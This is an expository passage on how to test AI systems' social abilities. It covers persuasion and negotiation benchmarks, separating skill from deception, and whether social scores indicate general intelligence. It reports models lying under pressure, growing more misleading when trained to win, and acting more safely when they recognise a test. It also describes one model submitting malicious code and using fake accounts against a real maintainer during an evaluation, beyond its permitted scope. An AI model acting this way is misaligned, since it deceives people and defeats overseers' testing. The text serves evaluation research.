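The figure a tester should report depends on how the machine will be used. A fraudster who sends a thousand messages may need only one victim, so the chance of at least one success is a good measure of the danger. An employer cares about the chance of no serious failures, which an average doesn't show. For a political campaign, the average change in opinion is probably enough.

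### Do measured outcomes solve the problem?

Testers can avoid many of these biases by recording the outcome instead of rating the performance. In a negotiation over a bicycle, for example, they can record the agreed price without judging how charming or long-winded the negotiator was.

Outcomes still vary by chance. Suppose people's final ratings of a claim have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two persuaders. The tester would need about 610 listeners for each persuader. If people's first ratings correlate at 0.8 with their final ones, adjusting for the first ratings cuts the number to about 220. Average earnings can be harder to estimate, since a single lucky sale may outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

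Some outcomes also depend on a judge's opinion. A job offer is based on what a recruiter thought of an interview, so it can reflect the recruiter's taste as much as a score out of ten does. Measuring a change of opinion relies on listeners' reports of their own views. Whether a new employee stays or a listener gives money depends less on anyone's impression, but it also depends on wages, savings and other things the candidate can't control.

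The outcome of a social task also does not show which ability produced it. A seller may get a high price by bargaining patiently or because the buyer is in a hurry. A large change in opinion may follow a sound argument or a list of false claims, and listeners in the persuasion experiments mostly failed to notice which claims were inaccurate. Verdicts about whether a system is human have a similar problem, since Zhang and colleagues found that the systems that wrote the most accurate captions were not always the ones that passed for human.

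## How can skill be separated from deception?

Deception means causing someone to believe something the candidate has reason to think is false. It can raise a candidate's score on every task described so far, and it is the whole task in the Turing test. A tester therefore has to find out how much of a candidate's success came from deceiving people, and whether the rules allowed it.

### Four cases

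The same false statement can be fair play in one test and cheating in another. Four cases come up in social tests:

- *Impersonation* is pretending to be human because the test demands it. The judges know about the pretence and are trying to catch it.
- *Permitted bluffing* is deception that the rules leave room for. Negotiators do it when they feign interest in something so that they can concede it later, and Cicero did it in Diplomacy.
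- *Forbidden lying* breaks a rule that the other side relies on, as when a job applicant invents a qualification.
- *Misleading by volume or selection* need not involve a single false statement. The candidate makes more claims than the listener can check, or leaves out the evidence against its case.

A long list of claims becomes deceptive if the candidate has reason to think the listener will end up believing something false, which is hard to establish from a transcript. Permitted and forbidden lies can also be hard to tell apart if the tester never stated the rules. When a buyer in a bargaining exercise invents a cheaper quote, one tester may see a clever bluff and another a lie. A lie rate is hard to interpret unless the tester decided beforehand which lies to allow.

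### Eugene Goostman's excuses

Impersonation can succeed because the judge expects very little. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that fooled about a third of its judges in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language. Vladimir Veselov, one of its developers, said they chose that age because someone so young can plausibly know some things and not others. When Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has and how many an ant has, it guessed three both times.

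An answer like that would normally expose a machine. Suppose a chatbot makes such a mistake in 60% of its chats, an adult native speaker in 3%, and a child writing in a foreign language in 40%. A judge who starts with even odds and then sees a mistake should be 95% sure that the witness is a machine if the alternative is an adult (60/63), but only 60% sure if the alternative is a child like Eugene (60/100). The character made bad answers much weaker evidence of a machine without improving the program's answers.

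The contest required pretence, so Goostman's developers broke no rule, but the human baseline was flawed. A fairer comparison would have asked the judges to tell Goostman apart from real 13-year-olds from Ukraine writing in English. GPT-4.5's shy, slangy persona also gave it an excuse for short or vague answers, but its judges compared it directly with a real person and usually picked it as the human.

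### Arguing for the wrong answer

In a persuasion test, the tester can control honesty by randomly assigning the candidate to argue for something true or something false. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 1,242 people in the United States. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most quiz takers chatted with a persuader while they answered, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest worked alone. For each question, the persuader received a random instruction to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders could win £10.

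The table gives the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly, and the percentage they answered as the persuader wanted.

| Persuader | Correct, when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct, when persuader argued for the wrong answer | Followed a truthful persuader | Followed a deceptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 | – | – |
| Person | 78.0 | 62.4 | 85.1 | 35.4 |
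| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 | 88.6 | 45.7 |

Claude was about as good at leading people away from the truth as towards it. It looks far better at arguing for the truth in the last two columns because people working alone already got 70% of the questions right. Claude raised that accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong ones, and the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. A high persuasion score alone therefore can't show whether a candidate has been leading people towards the truth or away from it.

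Claude led human persuaders by 10.3 percentage points when both had to mislead and by 3.5 when neither did. Quiz takers had little room to improve on easy questions, which may explain part of the difference. But when Schoenegger and colleagues removed the 12 easiest questions, the leads were still 9.7 and 2.7, though the smaller one could be due to chance. Some human persuaders may also have been reluctant to lie to a stranger for the chance of a small bonus. If so, part of Claude's lead in deception comes from that reluctance and not from greater skill.

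About 91% of the quiz takers paired with Claude realised they were talking to an AI, yet it still misled many of them. Recognising a machine, which is all a judge has to do in a Turing test, is evidently little protection against being deceived by one. However, Claude's lead started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, perhaps because quiz takers learned to distrust it.

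Some attempts to mislead were not lies, because the persuader could not know the right answer. A third of the questions in the pool were about events two weeks in the future, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day the question was asked, and for these the persuader knew only the recent trend. The design also gave the persuader no choice about whether to mislead, so it measured how well Claude could deceive people when told to, but not how readily it would do so otherwise.

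### Checking the claims

When candidates choose their own arguments, testers can check the facts afterwards. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Software then rated 466,769 claims from the conversations and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

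Several methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, and it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. A listener would therefore have heard at least nine inaccurate claims instead of about two, but also roughly twice as many accurate ones.

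The table shows three other changes, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |

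These results fit two explanations. False claims may persuade people, or models may make more mistakes when they try to produce a lot of evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than it did without that instruction. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

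Fact-checking finds false statements, but it can't show whether the candidate had reason to think them false. A model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong without being deceptive. To catch misleading omissions, fact-checkers would also need to compare the candidate's statements with a fair summary of the evidence, and people who disagree about the issue may also disagree about what a fair summary would include.

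### Comparing statements with beliefs

To tell a lie from a mistake, a tester needs some idea of what the candidate believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. They ask about the same fact in two ways:

1. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide.
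2. Neutral questions ask for the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions approach it indirectly.

Another language model works out what each answer commits the tested model to, and software compares these commitments. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model expressed in its neutral answers. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do any answers from a model whose neutral answers are inconsistent.

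This can give a different verdict from a fact-check. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so it is true that the rate was above 5%. A model could answer in four ways:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Fact-check of the answer under pressure | Comparison with belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest mistake |
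| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Lie that happens to be true |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. They list lie rates for ten of the models, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, and the remaining answers were mostly evasive or had no clear belief behind them. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more often. A test that counted only correct answers would have scored these models as more honest when they had only learned more facts.

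The models were from early 2025 or before, and the automatic scoring was imperfect, agreeing with the researchers' own labels in 86% of a sample. As a further check, the researchers asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers without the pressure, and its admissions of lying matched the automatic verdicts 84% of the time.

The pressure also takes different forms. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) includes private instructions to give the user a false story, requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and requests for disinformation. A user who requests disinformation knows the text is false, so a model that complies is helping to deceive other people but may still be honest with its own user. A single lie rate combines lying to the user with helping the user deceive others. It also excludes deception by omission, which the researchers deliberately did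 not measure.

### When honesty costs something

Social tasks put pressure on a candidate throughout a conversation, and the other person can ask follow-up questions. For this reason, *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses 60 conversational scenarios in which telling the truth makes a goal harder to reach. In one, the candidate represents a public health department that knows its flu shot doesn't work and causes serious heart problems in 5% of people. The instructions give the candidate reasons both for and against lying. It has to win support for the policy while a member of the public asks for a clear yes or no about the risks.

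Six models held 2,160 of these conversations, with GPT-4o playing the human. GPT-4o also sorted the candidates' behaviour into three classes: truthful (disclosing everything relevant), *partial lie* (leaving out important facts or dodging the question) and *falsification* (stating something untrue). These classifications agreed with the majority of three human raters 85% of the time.

| Model | Success at the goal (%) | Truthful (%) | Partial lie (%) | Falsification (%) |
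|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 41 | 53 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 73 | 40 | 50 | 9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 75 | 35 | 44 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74 | 31 | 39 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 7 | 63 | 30 |

GPT-4o and the smaller Mixtral model were equally successful at their goals, but the Mixtral model told outright falsehoods more than three times as often, a difference that success scores alone would not show. Llama 3 8B was rarely truthful and also did worst at its goals, so lying did not guarantee success.

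The scenarios were designed to give the models a reason to lie, so the low rates of truthfulness don't describe ordinary conversations. When Su and colleagues removed that reason from the scenarios about material gain, GPT-4o's rate of truthfulness rose from 38% to 70%, while its rate of falsification fell by only five percentage points. Most of the change came from fewer omissions and evasions, which a search for false statements would have missed.

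A tester would have to adapt these classes to the task. For example, a buyer who doesn't reveal the most she would pay is concealing a relevant fact, but negotiation courses teach people to do that. Another limitation is that GPT-4o, which simulates the counterpart, may accept a vague answer that would make a worried parent ask again, or become suspicious of one that most people would let pass.

### What happens when winning is the reward

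A test can also change the models being tested, because developers train them to do well on it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. For sales, a model wrote competing pitches from a real product description. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and, in one version of the method, also on the customers' reasons. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for misleading content.

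The table gives the results for the version that used the customers' reasons. An untrained model playing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model (%) | Misleading messages before training (%) | Misleading messages after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
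| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, yet training to win made their messages more misleading in five of these six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less misleading, so success didn't always depend on deception.

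Some of the increases are also smaller than they sound. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is the relative increase in Llama's share of deceptive pitches, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about three more deceptive pitches, which could easily be chance. The near tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media is much harder to dismiss.

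The biggest limitation is the simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini never receives the product, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone. El and Zou ran one check with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that the gain in appeal carries over to real readers, but nobody bought anything, left a bad review or asked for a refund. A test that rewards a single sale doesn't penalize a model for bad reviews or refunds, whereas one that scored repeat business might train it differently.

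### Games in which players must lie

Hidden-role games make deception part of the task. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who their partners are, while the villagers know only their own role. The werewolves eliminate a villager each night. By day, everyone argues about who the werewolves are and votes to remove a suspect. Among Us is similar. Impostors sabotage a spaceship while pretending to be ordinary crew members.

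In games such as Werewolf, lies are permitted bluffs because all the players have agreed to the rules. A tester can also measure both lying and lie detection in the same candidate by having it play both werewolf and villager. The tester should keep the two scores separate. Suppose one model wins 70% of its games as a werewolf and 40% as a villager, while another wins 50% as a werewolf and 60% as a villager. Both average 55% if they play each role equally often, even though the first is better at lying and the second is better at detecting lies.

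Deceiving and detecting deception are separate abilities that don't necessarily improve together. In 2025, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version of Among Us. Models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program practises tasks and is rewarded for success, were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This is not very surprising, since an impostor knows the truth and needs only one believable story, while a crew member has to work out which of several believable stories is false.

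A liar's results also depend on the listener. If seven people play Werewolf and two are werewolves, a villager who accuses another player at random will be right a third of the time. If the villagers do no better than that, even a clumsy werewolf will look skilled. People may be poor at detecting deception, since listeners in the 2026 persuasion study barely noticed when a partner's claims were inaccurate. Testers should therefore test every would-be deceiver against the same detectors and report how well those detectors do against known liars.

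A model that lies well in a game of Werewolf isn't necessarily dishonest elsewhere. It may refuse to mislead a customer, for example. Ren and colleagues similarly left obviously fictional settings out of their benchmark because such settings may not trigger genuine deceit.

### Should successful deception count as skill?

One could argue that a test of social ability should reward successful deception. To deceive someone, a candidate often has to judge what that person already knows, anticipate what they will check and keep its story consistent. These are social abilities, and Turing's test has always rewarded them. On this view, deception is a legitimate tactic, like setting a trap in chess, and should not lower a candidate's score.

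This is convincing for some lies. A successful lie is good evidence of ability only if the other person had a fair chance of catching it. An impostor who persuades a suspicious crew to eject an innocent player has shown considerable skill. The model that invented a silicone watch case did not show such skill, because its readers had no way to check the claim. Goostman's evasions also needed little understanding of the judge.

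A single score can't represent both skill and conduct, because a lie that raises a candidate's ability score may also be a reason to lower its conduct score. A company might want a negotiator that recognises bluffs and understands how to bluff, but never lies to its customers. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do).

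The two scores also need different tests. To measure ability, a tester can tell the candidate to deceive counterparts who have agreed to be deceived, as in Werewolf. To measure conduct, the tester can set a task in which lying would help but nobody has asked for it, then check the transcript for false statements and important omissions. The instruction matters because it can change how often a model lies. GPT-4o rarely told outright falsehoods in the standard version of AI-LieDar, but when Su and colleagues told it that lying was the best way to reach its goal, its rate of falsification rose by 40% in the scenarios about material gain.

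Su and colleagues suggest either taking a weighted average of success and honesty or using a chart that plots one against the other. The chart is more informative. With equal weights, a candidate that scores 90 for success and 40 for honesty ties with one that scores 65 for both, but a bank choosing an adviser for its customers would not regard them as equal. Another option is to set a minimum standard of honesty and rank only the candidates that meet it.

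Testers can also rerun a task with an instruction to be honest and see how much of the original success remains. In AI-LieDar, steering GPT-4o towards truthfulness reduced its success by up to 15% in the scenarios about material gain, and by less in the others. Honesty did not always reduce success. In one conversation, GPT-4o was trying to get a tenant who disliked noise to renew a lease in a building about to be renovated. It disclosed the work, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal. That took more skill than concealing the renovation, and a test that allowed lying might never have shown that the model could do it.

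### Candidates that recognise a test

A conduct score is useful only if the candidate behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered this problem in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

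Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a model went beyond the intended scope of an evaluation in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model's task was only to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

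Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that its justifications for this were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. As with the lies that Ren and colleagues measured, its answer to a neutral question poorly predicted what it did when it had a goal.

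Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The measured rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a model deceives people in 20% of the conversations it thinks are real and 2% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will deceive people in 5.6% of them. If its successor has the same habits but recognises 95% of tests, the figure falls to 2.9%. The measured rate of deception roughly halves, although the successor would deceive real customers just as often.

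Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. In the simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers.

More realistic scenarios would be harder for a model to recognise as tests. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "ABC Company" because they make a scenario look like an exercise. But the most realistic test of whether a model will deceive people uses real people, and this can involve them without their consent, as happened to the software maintainer in AISI's evaluation. Testers can partly avoid this problem by recruiting volunteers who know that a partner may deceive them, as Schoenegger and colleagues did, though a model may recognise that situation as a test too.

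Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning dismissed the situation as unreal. A model that does this on bad grounds in a test could do the same in real use. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test deserves much less weight, because it may show only that the model can identify what the testers want to see.

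## Would high scores across these tasks show general intelligence?

General intelligence usually means the ability to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. If a single such ability lay behind interviewing, bargaining, persuading and debating, the models that did best at one would tend to do best at the rest. Researchers have started to check this by testing the same models in many social situations. So far, strong models usually beat much weaker ones, but the ranking of similar models changes considerably between situations. Even if one model came first in every situation, that might reflect only a talent for conversation rather than general intelligence.

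### SOTOPIA's role-played scenes

In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), two players improvise a scene, and neither can see the other's goal. The researchers used GPT-4 to help write 90 scenarios and 40 characters with jobs, personalities and secrets. In one scene, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. The players alternate for up to 20 turns, speaking, gesturing or acting, and a judge then scores each of them on seven dimensions.

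The table gives the average scores of four language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Higher is better throughout.

| Dimension | Range | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the private goal | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
| Believability as the character | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
| Gaining new information | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
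| Relationship with the other player | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Financial and material gain | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Following social rules and laws | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

The models ranked in the same order on the first five dimensions, which looks like good evidence of a common ability. Yet MPT, the weakest on all five, was the best at keeping secrets. The differences in secret-keeping are tiny, and GPT-4 rated it poorly. Its scores correlated with people's at only 0.22, compared with 0.71 for achieving goals. MPT may also have revealed fewer secrets because it often failed to keep a conversation going. GPT-4 was also rating its own performances, although human raters' scores showed a similar trend.

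Written tests predicted these results less reliably. Llama 2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several tests of language understanding, but it struggled to stay in character and respond to the other player. It could also lower a better partner's performance. In a scene where the players had to find a mutual friend, GPT-4 failed because Llama 2 repeatedly failed to answer its questions.

Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with people on 20 scenes. For achieving their goals, people averaged 6.15 out of 10 when paired with another person and 5.95 when paired with GPT-4, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 when paired with people. When GPT-4's target as a buyer was $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly that, so any further haggling took the price above its target, whereas people started lower. But Zhou and colleagues had picked the scenes that were hardest for GPT-4, so the result doesn't show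 that people would outscore it on the other scenes.

*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many scenes so players can use what happened earlier. Models with a simple memory system got worse at achieving their goals as the scenes went on, while people did consistently well. A high score for one conversation may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would handle a long relationship, though newer models with better memory may have less trouble.

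### The Concordia contest

SOTOPIA's designers tested models on scenes that they could inspect in advance. The 2024 Concordia contest, named after its simulation software, tested how well AI agents cooperated with unfamiliar partners in scenarios the agents' developers hadn't seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which another language model acted as game master, deciding the results of each agent's actions.

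There were five kinds of situation:

- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Friends agree on a pub, although they prefer different ones and some may be shut.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher pay.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games in which they can cooperate or betray each other.

In *resident* scenarios, most of the group were copies of the entrant's agent, and the organisers wrote the other characters. In *visitor* scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others. An agent that did well only among copies of itself would do badly as a visitor.

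Twenty-five teams submitted agents. They all had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compared ways of directing a model, not the models. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the average was 0.43. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them.

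Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase, when the teams could see the scenarios, than on the final scenarios. These used the same five kinds of situation with different times, places and numbers of players. If the teams had tuned their agents too closely to the early versions, some of their success didn't carry over even to new scenarios of the same kind.

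The five leading agents and the baseline then played one another. The table gives their Elo ratings in both rounds.

| Agent | First round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind fell from first to last, while Cgcal rose from fourth to first. A *rank correlation* measures how similar two orders are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). For these six agents it is about −0.1. Three other ways of ranking the finalists put MegaMind fourth, which raises the correlation only to about 0.3.

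This is weaker evidence against carry-over than it looks, because the five leaders were almost level to begin with. With a 26-point lead, MegaMind should have beaten the fifth-placed agent only 54% of the time, so chance alone could have reordered the five. The change of partners may also have mattered. MegaMind chose from a set of "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while Cgcal looked for common ground but still considered its own profit. Cgcal's approach may work better among other strong agents, but one final isn't enough to establish that.

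### Do rankings carry over among newer models?

*GENSTRAT* (2026) compared ten models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on six strategy games, one of which was a negotiation over a contract with four issues. The models' ranking by earnings in the negotiation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with their ranking on *GENSTRAT*'s main leaderboard. Correlations for three card games and a board game ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. In the negotiation, the five weaker models accepted all but one of the deals that left a player worse off than walking away.

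These figures are high partly because the models differed so much. In the board game, all five frontier models did better than the other five, and the correlation was 0.79. If two rankings agreed only on which five models were stronger and ordered the models within each group at random, their correlation would still average 0.76. Among the leading models, success in one game predicted success in another less well. Claude Fable 5.1 came fifth on the main leaderboard and first in the board game, but between sixth and eighth in the card games.

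*SocialGym* (2026) found less carry-over between some kinds of social game. Ten mostly small or older models played 18 games. Their ranking on the matrix games, in which players choose at the same time from a small table of payoffs (as in the prisoner's dilemma), had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with their ranking across all 18. Their ranking on the games involving deception matched the full ranking for 43 of the 45 possible pairs of models. Some of this agreement is automatic because the deception games count towards the full ranking, but so do the matrix games.

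Negotiation hardly separated the models. GPT-5-mini led, and the other nine were within 27 Elo points of one another. Ratings spread out more in longer games, with a standard deviation of 89 points in open-ended games and 26 in single-round ones. A tester who uses only short tasks may therefore miss clear differences that longer tasks would show.

Strength in one social task can even go with worse results in another. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) measured whether models tended to persuade others or go along with them, then had them play Werewolf in random roles. The models more inclined to persuade won 40% to 51% of their games, while the more compliant ones won 54% to 57%. The study limited message length, which matters because AI's advantage in persuasion comes largely from how much it writes. A tendency to persuade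 isn't the same as skill at it, but the result makes sense, since a villager focused on winning the argument may miss clues to who is lying.

### What an average hides

Researchers usually summarise results on several tasks by averaging them. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which trains models using SOTOPIA, uses the plain average of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions as a measure of overall social intelligence. This lets a high score for achieving goals make up for leaking secrets.

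Such trade-offs are especially misleading if a job requires success at every task. Suppose an agent must succeed at an interview, a negotiation, a persuasion task and a debate. One candidate has a 96% chance of success at three of these and 12% at the fourth, while another has a 75% chance at each. Both average 75%, but if the results are independent, the first succeeds at all four 11% of the time and the second 32%. The overall score proposed for the I-athlon would hide the same kind of weakness.

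The psychologist Tom Griffiths has a plausible explanation for such uneven profiles, summarised in *From Imitation to Insight*, a report by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl on a 2025 conference in Cambridge. Models tend to do better when the right output is common in their training data and when the type of task is familiar. Training a model to reason reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. A model may therefore negotiate a salary well because its training data contains a lot of advice about salaries. Villegas Moreno and colleagues recommend using pairs of tasks that differ only in how familiar they are. A tester could keep the payoffs of the salary negotiation but present it as a dispute over grazing rights between two invented villages. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model had learned more about salaries than about bargaining.

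### Why social ability might be central

One argument for taking social tests seriously is the *social intelligence hypothesis*, which holds that large brains helped our ancestors mainly by enabling them to deal with one another. Groups that could coordinate and share knowledge could live in places as different as the tundra and the Kalahari. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2012) explains that, on this view, reasoning and problem-solving are by-products of social ability. For example, people were helped to survive by belonging to a society that could invent chess, rather than by being good at chess themselves.

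If the hypothesis is right, negotiation and argument test abilities close to those that drove the evolution of human intelligence. But abilities that evolved together in people don't have to appear together in a machine. Chess programs play well without any social ability, although the hypothesis treats skill at chess as a by-product of social ability. Conversely, a language model could learn from text how people talk their way through a dispute and still be unable to solve an unfamiliar problem.

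Edmonds and Gershenson also stress that conversation requires learning. Someone who can't form new memories may seem normal until the conversation returns to an earlier subject. A program that no longer learns might pass a short test but fail a longer one. They still think that passing a suitably long Turing test would establish an intelligence as impressive as our own, because we credit other people with intelligence on similar evidence.

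In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argue that human-level intelligence has already arrived. The way we judge people gives that claim some support, since we call colleagues intelligent without examining their brains. But we have usually seen a colleague do much more than talk. Social tests can supply only part of the evidence, and the rest has to come from tasks such as mathematics, science and practical planning.

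Gary Marcus, the psychologist who helped organise the 2015 workshop on replacing the Turing test, rejects the idea that conversational ability shows general intelligence. In Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, he accepts that language models arguably pass but calls them "deeply flawed imitators". Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, says the test is irrelevant because the models only predict sequences of words. Developers do train them to predict words, but that doesn't settle what abilities they need to do it well. To predict the next line of a negotiation, for instance, a model may have to track what each side wants.

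Another objection is that no intelligence is general. Edmonds and Gershenson base this partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. *Imitation and Intelligence* (Forward, 2025) reports that the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik made a similar argument at the Cambridge conference. She said that there are only trade-offs, and that current AI is good at pursuing a set goal but lacks the curiosity and play with which children explore. But most logically possible problems never arise, so despite the theorems, one system could still beat another at nearly everything people care about, and that is general enough for most purposes.

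### A machine with every answer stored

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a conversation test without any intelligence. It only looks up replies in a vast table, which contains a sensible response to anything a judge might say at any point in a conversation of up to an hour. The replies are those a fictional Aunt Bertha would have given, so any intelligence in the conversation is hers.

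Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that this machine is logically possible but argues that it could not physically exist. He starts with how much a judge can learn from a sample of questions. Suppose a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it can respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. A judge tries *k* sequences at random, and the machine responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do so well is less than:

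*e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. The judge can therefore be almost certain that the machine could also handle a large share of the questions nobody asked.

Shieber then calculates how much storage a table would need to do this. English carries about one bit per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each extra character. He generously estimates that the universe could store 10<sup>200</sup> bits, or about 2<sup>664</sup>. The table would exceed that capacity after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the universe could store 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the limit would still be about 800 words. By the same arithmetic, the table would fill a one-terabyte disk after about 43 characters.

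Passing is therefore strong evidence, though not logical proof, that the machine isn't using a complete lookup table. Shieber doesn't claim to have shown that a machine that passes must be intelligent, because another objection might succeed even though Block's fails.

His calculation also assumes that judges choose from all possible remarks, while real judges keep to a small part of that range, often small talk. A program needs far less storage if it has prepared replies only to likely questions and can dodge the rest, as Eugene Goostman did. ChatGPT also did much better on copied interview questions than on original ones, which suggests that partial memorisation can raise scores considerably.

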